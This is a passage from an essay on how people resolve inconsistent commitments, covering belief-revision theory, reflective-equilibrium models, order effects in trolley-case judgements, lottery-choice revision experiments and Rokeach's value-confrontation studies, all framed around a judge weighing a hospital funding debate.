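In the hospital case, the judge wants to get rid of a contradiction, so the relevant subsets are the largest consistent ones. (AGM originally assumed that *K* contains everything that follows from it. An inconsistent set would then contain every sentence whatever, so later logicians adapted the construction to plain lists of beliefs like hers.) There are three such subsets:

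- {equality, spending rule}
- {spending rule, verdict for the patient}
- {equality, verdict for the patient}

If the selection function picks one subset, the judge makes one of the three repairs in the first table. If it picks both subsets that contain equality, she keeps equality and becomes undecided about everything else, including the fund. Picking all three treats the commitments fairly, but she loses all of them because the subsets have nothing in common.

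She can't use consistency to choose among the three subsets, since all of them are consistent. The same holds for larger conflicts. If *n* commitments conflict and removing any one of them ends the conflict, there are exactly *n* largest consistent subsets, each missing a different commitment. Consistency determines a single repair only when *n* is one, which means that a commitment contradicts itself or the agreed facts.

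Gärdenfors and Makinson later proposed that a ranking of beliefs by entrenchment should guide the selection. The more entrenched a belief is, the less willing the person is to give it up, so when she must give something up, she chooses what is least entrenched. One condition on the ranking is that if one belief implies another, the implied belief must be at least as entrenched, because she can't give it up and keep the belief that implies it.

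None of the judge's three commitments implies another, so this condition allows her to rank them in any order. Without ties, there are six possible orders, and each of the three repairs follows from two of them. If she ranks the spending rule lowest, she gives it up and keeps her intuition about the patient. If she ranks that intuition lowest, she funds screening. She has to supply the ranking herself, because the theory only determines which repair follows from it.

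Entrenchment gives us one way to define manipulation. If the judge was least attached to the spending rule before the debate, a debater who gets her to give up her verdict about the patient instead has led her to resolve the inconsistency in a way she wouldn't have by herself. But this definition works only if she had a definite ranking of her commitments beforehand, and a debater may also change that ranking, for example by calling her verdict a gut reaction. She then still follows the theory, because she gives up the commitment that is least entrenched by the end of the debate.

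### Reflective equilibrium as a tie-breaker

Reflective equilibrium doesn't rank the judge's commitments either, because it lets her revise her principles or her verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with rival accounts of justification that treat some of a person's moral beliefs as fixed.

The judge could adopt a further rule that principles always take priority, but it would be hard to apply. Rawls thought that people have considered judgements at all levels of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. "Every life counts equally", for example, can be both a principle that organises the judge's other views and a judgement that any principle has to respect.

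Still, the method also requires a person's beliefs to support one another, which might favour one repair over the others. Researchers have tried to make this requirement precise. Freivogel (2021), in *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory*, used a theory of belief change from logic. Beisbart and colleagues built their own model and ran it on a computer.

In their model, an agent has a set of commitments *C* and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles. She starts with commitments *C*₀. A formula scores each combination of commitments and theory:

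*Z* = *α*<sub>A</sub> · *A*(*C*, *T*) + *α*<sub>S</sub> · *S*(*T*) + *α*<sub>F</sub> · *F*(*C* | *C*₀)

*A* measures account, which is how closely the consequences of the theory match the commitments. *S* measures systematicity, which is high when a few principles have many consequences. *F* measures faithfulness, which falls when the agent drops or denies commitments she started with. The three weights add up to one.

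The agent first chooses the theory that scores best with her current commitments. Then she chooses the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on until neither choice changes anything. When several options tie, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

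Their examples use seven sentences, *s*₁ to *s*₇, and two potential principles:

- *s*₁ implies *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅ and not-*s*₆.
- *s*₂ implies *s*₅, *s*₆, *s*₇ and not-*s*₄.

One agent starts with the commitments *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅. Because *s*₂ implies not-*s*₄, she has to give up one of the two. She gives up *s*₂, because the single principle *s*₁ accounts for *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅ together, whereas *s*₂ is hard to combine with her other commitments in a simple theory. Consistency alone would have let her give up either one. The further requirement that her commitments support each other settled the choice, and no one had to say which commitment was more entrenched.

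Another agent starts with *s*₃, *s*₄, *s*₅, *s*₆ and *s*₇, which are consistent but untidy. The principle *s*₁ covers the first three and *s*₂ covers the last three, but she can't hold both principles. She can end up in either of two equally good positions. She either accepts *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₄ and *s*₅ and denies *s*₂ and *s*₆, or accepts *s*₂, *s*₅, *s*₆ and *s*₇ and denies *s*₁ and *s*₄. Either way, she denies one of *s*₄ and *s*₆, both of which she accepted at the start. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues print, her opening theory consisted of *s*₂ and *s*₃. The pair *s*₁ and *s*₇ would have scored just as well, so a random draw determined which position she reached.

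The hospital case is closer to the second example than the first. If we put only the judge's three commitments and their negations into the model, her three minimal repairs get the same score whatever the weights. This is because the model counts sentences and the inferences between them, and each commitment is related in the same way to the other two. To break the tie, we would have to add more of her beliefs, such as her views on emergency wards or on promises. A debater can also bring up more of her beliefs, and it can choose which ones.

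Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out how strongly the agent holds each commitment, and that a real person might use this to decide what to give up. They say this strength would be easy to add, but they wanted to limit the number of adjustable quantities. The weights on account, systematicity and faithfulness raise a similar problem. Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and how conservative the model is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself, the topic or the person should fix the weights.

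### How many equilibria are within reach

In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants over a wide range of starting points, weights and sets of arguments. Two or more end states tied for the best score in 58% of the set-ups. For versions that use the original scoring method, the figure was 62%, and the average number of best end states was five, though it varied greatly.

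An agent may not be able to reach all of these from where she starts, so *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* also counts the end states reached when the program follows every tied option instead of picking one. With the original model, the average number of end states ranged from one or two under most weights to 17 when systematicity had a weight of 0.8. But a tie doesn't always affect where the process ends. In some variants the process branched often, but many of the branches led to the same end state.

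The best end states also lay further apart when faithfulness had less weight. This is expected, because faithfulness keeps every end state closer to the same initial commitments. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes that longer or bolder reflection will bring a judge to one answer, since the more willing she is to give up her initial commitments, the further apart her possible answers are.

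Freivogel and Cacean warn that results depend heavily on the details of each set-up, and they draw no general conclusion about how well the models perform. Their simulated agents have opinions on only six to nine sentences, so the 58% is not an estimate of how many people have several equilibria. It does show that the possibility Rawls admitted doesn't arise only in rare or carefully chosen examples.

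The simulated agents reflect alone. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to simulate a community, and found that its members rarely converged on a small number of equilibria even though each was guaranteed to reach one.

These programs settle ties at random, but in a debate, the next debater to speak can settle a tie and has a reason to prefer one outcome.

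### The order in which conflicts come up

A debater may be able to influence the outcome just by controlling the order of the questions, without saying anything about which commitment is weakest. List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies an agent who decides on connected propositions one at a time, with earlier decisions constraining later ones. The process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of the decisions.

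Suppose the judge is inclined to accept equality, the spending rule and the verdict for the patient, but has never considered them together. She then judges them one at a time. If her earlier answers imply an answer to the next question, she gives that answer. Otherwise she follows her inclination.

| Order of the questions | Accepted | Ruled out by earlier answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, spending rule, patient | Equality, spending rule | The verdict for the patient | Screening |
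| Patient, equality, spending rule | The verdict for the patient, equality | The spending rule | The patient |

She starts with the same three inclinations and follows the same procedure both times, but she ends with different commitments and a different decision about the fund, because whichever commitment comes up last gives way. If equality comes last, she keeps her commitment to the patient and denies that lives count equally.

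List calls this kind of process "priority-to-the-past". He proves that a strong kind of path dependence occurs if and only if the agent's initial inclinations violate a condition he calls strong consistency. The judge's inclinations violate it. A weaker kind occurs if and only if the agent's inclinations satisfy that condition but the agent hasn't accepted everything that follows from them. For example, another judge might accept equality and the spending rule but have no opinion about the patient. She leaves the question about the patient open if it comes first, but if it comes last, she has to answer that the fund shouldn't treat the patient.

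The result applies to groups as well as individuals. If the panel of three judges described earlier votes on the three commitments one at a time and treats each vote as binding, the outcome for the fund depends on which question it leaves until last. List points out that path dependence makes decisions vulnerable to strategic agenda-setting, in which someone arranges the order to get the outcome they want.

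The rule that earlier answers bind later ones is itself a choice. Polus gave up his earliest answer because he and Socrates treated his later admissions as settled. So a debater arguing for screening should ask about the patient last if it knows the judge will stand by her earlier answers, and first if she tends to correct them in light of later ones.

Order matters for circular preferences too. Suppose the judge prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she compares two of the plans and then compares the one she prefers with the third, the third always wins. If she starts with A and B, she keeps A, and then C beats A. Starting with B and C leads her to A, and starting with C and A leads her to B.

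A judge could protect herself by looking at all her commitments at once before she decides. Their order would then give none of them an advantage, but she would still have three consistent subsets and no rule for choosing among them.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Unlike the judge in List's model, real people don't follow her procedure exactly, but order affects them too, including those who reason about moral principles for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave hypothetical moral cases to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied the order of the cases.

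Two of the cases came from the trolley problem. In both, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you intervene. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but wrong to push the man. Many also feel that the cases are alike, since each involves killing one person to save five. These three views are inconsistent, like the judge's three commitments.

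The order of the cases affected which view people gave up. Schwitzgebel (2012) explains in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that people who saw Push first condemned it and then tended to condemn Switch to a similar degree, giving up the view that flipping the switch is acceptable. People who saw Switch first usually accepted it but still thought Push was wrong, so about half of them rated the two cases differently and in effect gave up the view that the cases are alike. Philosophers were as sensitive to the order as non-philosophers.

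At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of the double effect, the general principle that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect of bringing it about. Philosophers often use the doctrine to explain why one may flip the switch but not push the man. Respondents had to say, with no mention of boxcars, whether using one person's death as a means to saving several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving them.

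The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. The questionnaire also included a pair of cases on moral luck, about whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who happens to get home safely. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to see a difference, 70% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

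All the philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered. Schwitzgebel thinks the order of the cases influenced their verdicts, and that some of them then chose a principle to justify those verdicts.

Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, asked how this differs from finding the principle that underlies our judgements, which he considers the proper way to do ethics. Adjusting principles to fit verdicts is also half of what reflective equilibrium recommends. Schwitzgebel replied that someone who rationalises may still arrive at the truth, but he is concerned that philosophers' principles vary with something they wouldn't themselves accept as a reason. Both points seem right. Accepting Switch, rejecting Push and endorsing the doctrine is a coherent view, and so is condemning both and rejecting the doctrine. But which view a philosopher holds may depend on a randomised questionnaire.

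### The second experiment

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone saw Switch and either Push or a new case called Drop, in random order. In Drop, you pull a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

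Half the participants were told to reflect before answering, consider arguments on both sides, and think about how they would respond to variants of the case. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The table gives the average ratings.

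| Case | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch moved by a full point and ratings of Push by less than a third of a point. In belief-revision terms, the verdict on Push looks more entrenched, so when people feel pressure to treat the cases alike, they mostly change their verdict on Switch. Among participants who saw Switch before Push, 24% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push before Switch. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

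Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find a smaller order effect among philosophers than among other academics, even among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or already had a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the cases the same was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. That difference is larger than for the other philosophers, but it comes from only 99 people and the gap between the groups could be due to chance. Instructions to reflect made people more likely to distinguish the cases but did not detectably reduce the influence of order. However, a 15-second wait allows much less reflection than an hour of debate.

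The effect on principles, however, did not reappear in 2015. That year, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% endorsed it after seeing Push or Drop first. The difference is small, opposite in direction to the earlier effect, and well within chance. Non-philosophers' endorsement also shifted in the opposite direction, from 51% to 58%, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for this. The questionnaire left out the earlier one's cases about moral luck and added others. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier result.

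The evidence that order has an effect is therefore much stronger for verdicts than for principles. Order changed verdicts on individual cases in both experiments, but it changed endorsement of the doctrine in only one. Even in that experiment, it did not change philosophers' views on a related principle about the difference between acting and failing to act.

The 2015 experiment did find that the principles people endorsed could depend on which cases they had read. Participants also judged whether helping several people by harming one in a personal, face-to-face way is better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% called the personal way better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push, where the harm involves physical contact. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after reading Push and 50%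 after reading Drop. This is odd because the doctrine treats the two cases alike, since in both the victim's death is the means of saving the five. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that Push makes people more eager for a principle that separates it from Switch, and that the doctrine was conveniently available.

The order of cases may even have influenced moral philosophy. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Mike Otsuka quoted his own conjecture about trolley cases in which the side track loops back towards the five. Most philosophers think it permissible to divert the trolley in these cases, and he wondered whether they would if they had first met them alongside a case like Push. When he taught the cases to undergraduates in that order, a majority of those who voted said it was wrong to kill the one person. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published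 papers on the trolley problem and had seen no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

### One counterexample

The boxcar experiments presented cases and left people to notice any conflict between them. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) started instead with a principle its participants strongly endorsed, the utilitarian one that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. In two experiments, participants then considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people judge it wrong to act on that principle. Participants believed the principle less afterwards, and the change persisted.

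A verdict on one case can override a general principle that a person sincerely accepts. A philosopher might have expected people to keep the principle and treat the dilemma as an exception, or to decide that their reaction to the dilemma was a bias, as many moral arguments try to persuade them to do. The result fits what AGM would predict if the verdict was more entrenched than the principle, which is likely because nearly everybody gives the same verdict on this dilemma.

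The verdict for the named patient is much less secure, but debaters can also bring up other cases. To weaken the spending rule, the debater for the patient could ask whether the hospital should close its emergency ward and send the money abroad, where it would save more people. Few judges would agree, and one who refuses has a reason to doubt the rule apart from the patient's case. The debater for screening could instead ask whether the hospital should pay for one transplant or for vaccines that would save a thousand children. A judge who chooses the vaccines has relied on the rule and will find it harder to abandon in the patient's case.

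## Experiments in which people could revise inconsistent choices

Economists have run experiments in which people see a conflict among their own choices and decide for themselves what to change. Most use lotteries, which are gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. The conflicts involve rules of rational choice such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

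### Savage's correction

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to the American statistician Leonard Savage at a symposium in Paris. In the version Savage later published, a person chooses first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4, each decided by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
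| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles. Savage's sure-thing principle says people should ignore such tickets. Without them the two pairs are identical, so someone who takes gamble 1 should also take gamble 3. Savage at first preferred 1 and 4, but on reflection he switched from 4 to 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Keeping 4 and switching from 1 to 2 would have been just as consistent. Allais did not think the original choices were an error.

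Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave 29 people an argument against whatever they had chosen in problems of this kind, then let them choose again. The most common response was still to violate the principle. The sample was small and no money was at stake, but most economists came to treat such violations as real preferences, according to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026).

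### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reopened the question with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood both the rule and her choices. Their experiment had three parts:

1. Participants saw 18 abstract rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries worth up to $30. For each rule they decided whether the experimenters should apply it on their behalf or whether they would rather choose for themselves.
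2. They made 33 lottery choices of their own. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked lotteries likely to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned.

One of the rules is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is gone. A question listed in the online appendix to *When Choices Are Mistakes* tests it with these lotteries:

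- Grey: a 40% chance of $6, otherwise nothing.
- Black: a 20% chance of $10, otherwise nothing.
- White: a 20% chance of $7, otherwise nothing.

White is a worse version of Black, but such a decoy can make the option it resembles look more attractive. Suppose a participant chooses Black when all three lotteries are offered and Grey when White is removed. She then sees both choices beside the rule, with a note that the rule would have selected Black the second time. She can restore consistency by choosing Black both times or Grey both times, but these revisions imply opposite preferences between the two lotteries. Eighteen people who had endorsed the rule broke it on this question. Fifteen of them changed a lottery choice, three left the conflict in place, and nobody dropped the rule.

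People might endorse rules merely to please the experimenter or to save themselves effort. To detect this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six control rules, each the reverse of a real one. The control for transitivity, for example, makes someone who prefers A to B and B to C take C over A. The other real rules in the table are these:

- Dominance: take a lottery if it gives a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
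- Independence: a preference between two lotteries should survive mixing each with the same third lottery.
- Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share should not change which one a person prefers.
- Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair comes up again.

| Rule | Endorsed it | Conflicts | Left in place | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
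| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Consistency | 85% | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Control rules | 11% | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

(In the few remaining cases, people did both or changed their lotteries in a way that still broke the rule.)

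Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. People broke rules they had endorsed 30% of the time and rules they had not endorsed 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they resolved a conflict with a real rule, they changed their lottery choices rather than the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the control rules. In belief-revision terms, the real rules were usually more entrenched than the choices. Horne and colleagues found the reverse with their moral dilemma, though a slight preference between two gambles is much easier to give up than the conviction that an act is wrong.

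### Quick revisions and unresolved conflicts

More than a third of the conflicts with real rules stayed unresolved, possibly in part because participants got tired. They left 31% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version, where choosing for themselves cost participants $1 and they had more conflicts to resolve, the share rose from 33% to 65% between the first and last opportunities. Leaving a conflict in place may therefore not mean that a person has decided it is acceptable.

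Changing a choice to fit the rule is not always a sign of careful thought either. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using only the independence rule and its reverse. Participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among people with below-average scores, 36% changed their lotteries to fit the rule and 17% dropped it. Among people with above-average scores, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped the rule. People who changed their lotteries first clicked after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the rule.

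Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a fast click could mean that people strongly prefer the rule, or that they use rules to settle choices they find hard. One participant wrote that the lotteries that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". If she had no firm preference to begin with, she got her answer from the rule, and calling her first choice a mistake seems too strong.

### Investing for retirement

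Participants who endorse a rule in advance may feel bound by it later. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, avoided this by asking 596 Cornell students only about their choices. The students made hypothetical investments that determined how much they could spend each year from age 65. They saw the same investments in several forms, such as a chain of chance events and a single list of final amounts with their probabilities. Across these two forms, 26.1% of the students who later returned for a second session made inconsistent choices at first.

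Benjamin and colleagues then put the two answers on one screen and asked students whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently. Students could revise one answer, both or neither. When their preferences formed a cycle, they could rank the options or decline to.

About half of these opportunities to revise concerned pairs of answers that were already consistent. If students were changing answers just because someone had asked, they would have changed these too. They changed them only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for inconsistent pairs. The comparison doesn't fully rule out pressure from the experimenter, since showing two inconsistent answers on one screen is a hint. Benjamin and colleagues regard such pressure as the central limitation of this kind of experiment.

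The 237 students who returned two to four weeks later went through the procedure twice. Their inconsistencies between different forms of a question fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and their cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random error in the students' choices fell by 70%, and found no systematic change in how much risk they would accept. The estimate of the change in risk-taking is noisy, but if it is right, the procedure made individual students more consistent without pushing them as a group towards safer or riskier investments.

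The one exception was a principle that Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals. Under this principle, roughly, a decision should not depend on what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. The students became no more consistent with it through several rounds of reconsideration in both sessions. They had readily revised other choices, so tiredness or a general reluctance to change is an unlikely explanation. Many of them may have thought that what would have happened was a good reason for choosing as they did.

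### An argument against each choice

None of these participants heard an argument for resolving an inconsistency one way rather than another. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) contrast Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach with experiments that, like Slovic and Tversky's, present people with an argument about the choices they have just made.

Results differ most on the sure-thing principle. In a modern repetition of Slovic and Tversky's test, 147 people chose for real money between pairs of gambles like those in Savage's table. At first, 87 respected the principle and 60 violated it. The violators then read Savage's case for respecting it, and the others read Allais's case for violating it in the way he thought reasonable. Everyone then chose again.

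| First choices | Argument they read | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| 87 respected the principle | Allais's | 33 |
| 60 violated the principle | Savage's | 32 |

The switches almost cancelled out, with 60 people violating the principle before the arguments and 61 afterwards. At first the violators divided about evenly between Allais's pattern (gambles 1 and 4 in Savage's table), which has a reason behind it, and the opposite pattern (gambles 2 and 3), which nobody is known to defend. After the arguments, 50 showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the opposite one.

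For a judge in a debate, the number of switches matters more than the stable total. After one short argument, 65 of the 147 people changed sides on the principle. Some would have done so anyway, because people often choose differently when they meet the same lotteries again. But 53% of the people who read Savage's argument adopted the pattern he defended, compared with 36% of those who read Allais's. The difference suggests that people were not simply obeying whichever argument the experimenter gave them. In a related experiment, people were just as likely to switch when they saw both arguments as when they saw only the one against their choice.

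Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw a rule and the choices in which they had broken it, but no argument for breaking it. This may be why the two kinds of experiment produced different results on independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

### Violations that people stand by

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the rules in other ways too. Ordinary rules may look more sensible next to absurd control rules, and people who see each conflict separately may not notice how often they break a rule. Only people who had endorsed a rule could revise their answers when their choices conflicted with it, so the count left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start.

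Herweg and colleagues ran their own experiment at the University of Bonn, without control rules. It covered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. Participants reviewed all their choices relating to a rule together, including those that already complied, whether or not they had endorsed the rule. The experiment also used lotteries that give people a reason to break a rule. In this example, a random draw picks the column, and the top row gives each column's chance of being drawn.

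| Lottery | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the dominance rule favours the first. Yet a person who takes the first lottery may end up in the last column with nothing, knowing that she could have had €30. If she takes the second, she can miss out on at most €21. She may prefer to give up a slightly higher chance of €9 to avoid the greater regret.

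Without the control rules, endorsement varied much more: 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up endorsing the rule and complying with it, and intentional if she ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Their main results come from 237 people, each classified once per rule. About a quarter of these cases fell clearly into one category or the other, and 70% of those violations were intentional.

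Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's comes from which participants the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not endorsed the rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule.

| Rule | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
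| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Both ways of counting introduce bias. Nielsen and Rehbeck left out the people most likely to defend their violations. The Bonn definitions count a participant as an intentional violator if she never endorsed a rule, broke it and then clicked through the review without changing anything, though she may only have been tired or bored. Herweg and colleagues reply that people had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. So some people rejected a rule after seeing their choices, but most of those classed as intentional violators had rejected it before they began.

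Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't show what the other lottery would have paid. Nobody violated dominance, because the better lottery was now obvious. For the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. This counts against regret as the main explanation, since people stood by their violations even when they saw no specific payoff they could regret missing.

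### Separating the results by rule

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and reproduced the published figures. They then tested each rule separately and weighted participants more equally, because people with many conflicts had been counted many times. People changed their lotteries to fit a rule reliably more often than to fit its reverse for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck had already found no difference for independence, a separate rule, in their online experiment. People there changed their lotteries to fit in 31% of conflicts with the rule and 31% of conflicts with its reverse.

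In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 451 people, in a preregistered study that tested only one rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had endorsed the rule and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% among people who had endorsed and broken the reverse rule. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both rates were lower than in the original laboratory data, where they were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 78% of participants endorsed the rule and 51% endorsed its reverse. The reverse rule was designed to be absurd, so many of the people who were willing to let it determine their choices probably did not understand what they were endorsing.

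Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations only when the rule is simple enough to see what went wrong. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's coloured circles, and people rarely corrected violations of dominance or independence. Consistency is the simplest rule, and people changed their lotteries in 79% of conflicts with it, but the difference from its reverse was not reliable because there were only seven conflicts with the reverse to compare. We can therefore conclude little from the lack of a reliable difference for consistency and branch independence.

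Bayle and colleagues also conclude that people who keep violating independence are rejecting it. Their point about complexity weakens this conclusion, since a person who can't see how her choices break a rule hasn't rejected it by keeping them. The experiment with Allais's and Savage's arguments is better evidence of rejection, because its participants read an explanation of how the principle applied to their own two choices.

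### Trading against preference reversals

A trader can pressure a person to revise inconsistent choices by making her lose money, without explaining any rule. Economists have long studied preference reversals, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down. Suppose she prefers a 90% chance of 10 euros to a 20% chance of 50 euros, but values the first bet at 8 euros and the second at 11. A trader can sell her the second bet for 11 euros, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy the first back for 8, leaving her with no bet and 3 euros poorer.

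*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reports experiments in which traders exploited people in this way. The reversals faded as people's losses mounted. Gustafsson treats the money pump as a thought experiment about rationality, but in these experiments people learned from it.

It is harder to say what people learned from this. The person in the example can stop the losses by choosing the long shot over the safer bet, by lowering her price for the long shot or by raising her price for the safer bet. The first change makes the long shot her favourite, while the other two can leave the safer bet as her favourite. She might decide that 11 euros was always too much for a one-in-five chance, and so learn something about what she wants. Or she might notice that quoting 11 euros costs her money and quote less, without rethinking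 either bet. In both cases the trader sees the same new price and the reversal disappears.

The second explanation needs fewer assumptions, because a person can learn from losing money whether or not she has a settled preference to discover. Cubitt and Sugden's proof that people can be safe from money pumps without having consistent preferences also favors the second explanation. Evidence for the first explanation would have to show that the new prices lasted after the trader left, and that people accepted them as a better account of what the bets were worth to them.

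### Experimenters with no stake in the repair

In these experiments, only the traders gained from what people did about an inconsistency. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose questions likely to produce conflicts, as a debater would, but they set no default way to resolve them and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Even in the experiment with opposing arguments, the side each person read depended only on her first choices. Nearly all the decisions were about money, usually small or hypothetical sums, and a person who changed her mind about a lottery lost little.

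The judge of the hospital fund has more to lose, and each debater has a stake in which commitment she gives up. If she responds like the people who followed a rule within half a minute, the debater arguing for screening may not need long to persuade her.

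## Experiments in which people were confronted with conflicts among their values

Unlike the economists, Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, cared how people resolved their inconsistencies. Starting in 1966, he spent years showing students a conflict among values they already held, hoping they would resolve it by caring more about equality. He called the method self-confrontation, and other psychologists call it value confrontation. A debater arguing for screening would be in much the same position, since it also wants one particular commitment to give way.

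Rokeach defined a value as a lasting belief that some way of acting or some state of the world is preferable to the alternatives. He thought a person has thousands of attitudes towards particular things but only a few dozen values, and that the values shape the attitudes. Changing one value might therefore change many attitudes, but it should also be difficult because, as Bardi and Goodwin explain, psychologists see values as central to a person's sense of self. Other experimenters had created inconsistencies, either by getting people to act against their attitudes or by telling them that people who mattered to them disagreed. Rokeach wanted to expose inconsistencies that people already had but weren't aware of, which is what a debater claims to do when it questions the judge.

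### Freedom and equality

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes Rokeach's procedure in detail. A session went roughly as follows:

1. Each student ranked 18 values, including freedom, equality, wisdom and family security, in order of importance to her.
2. She guessed how Michigan State students on average would rank them, and then saw the actual order. Freedom came first and equality eleventh.
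3. The experimenter told her that students in general were apparently much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.
4. She said whether she sympathised with the civil rights movement and whether she was involved in it.
5. She saw where students with different answers to that question had placed the two values.
6. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights might care a great deal about their own freedom but be indifferent to other people's, while supporters wanted freedom for others too.
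7. She compared her own ranking with these figures and marked whether she was satisfied with where she had put each value.

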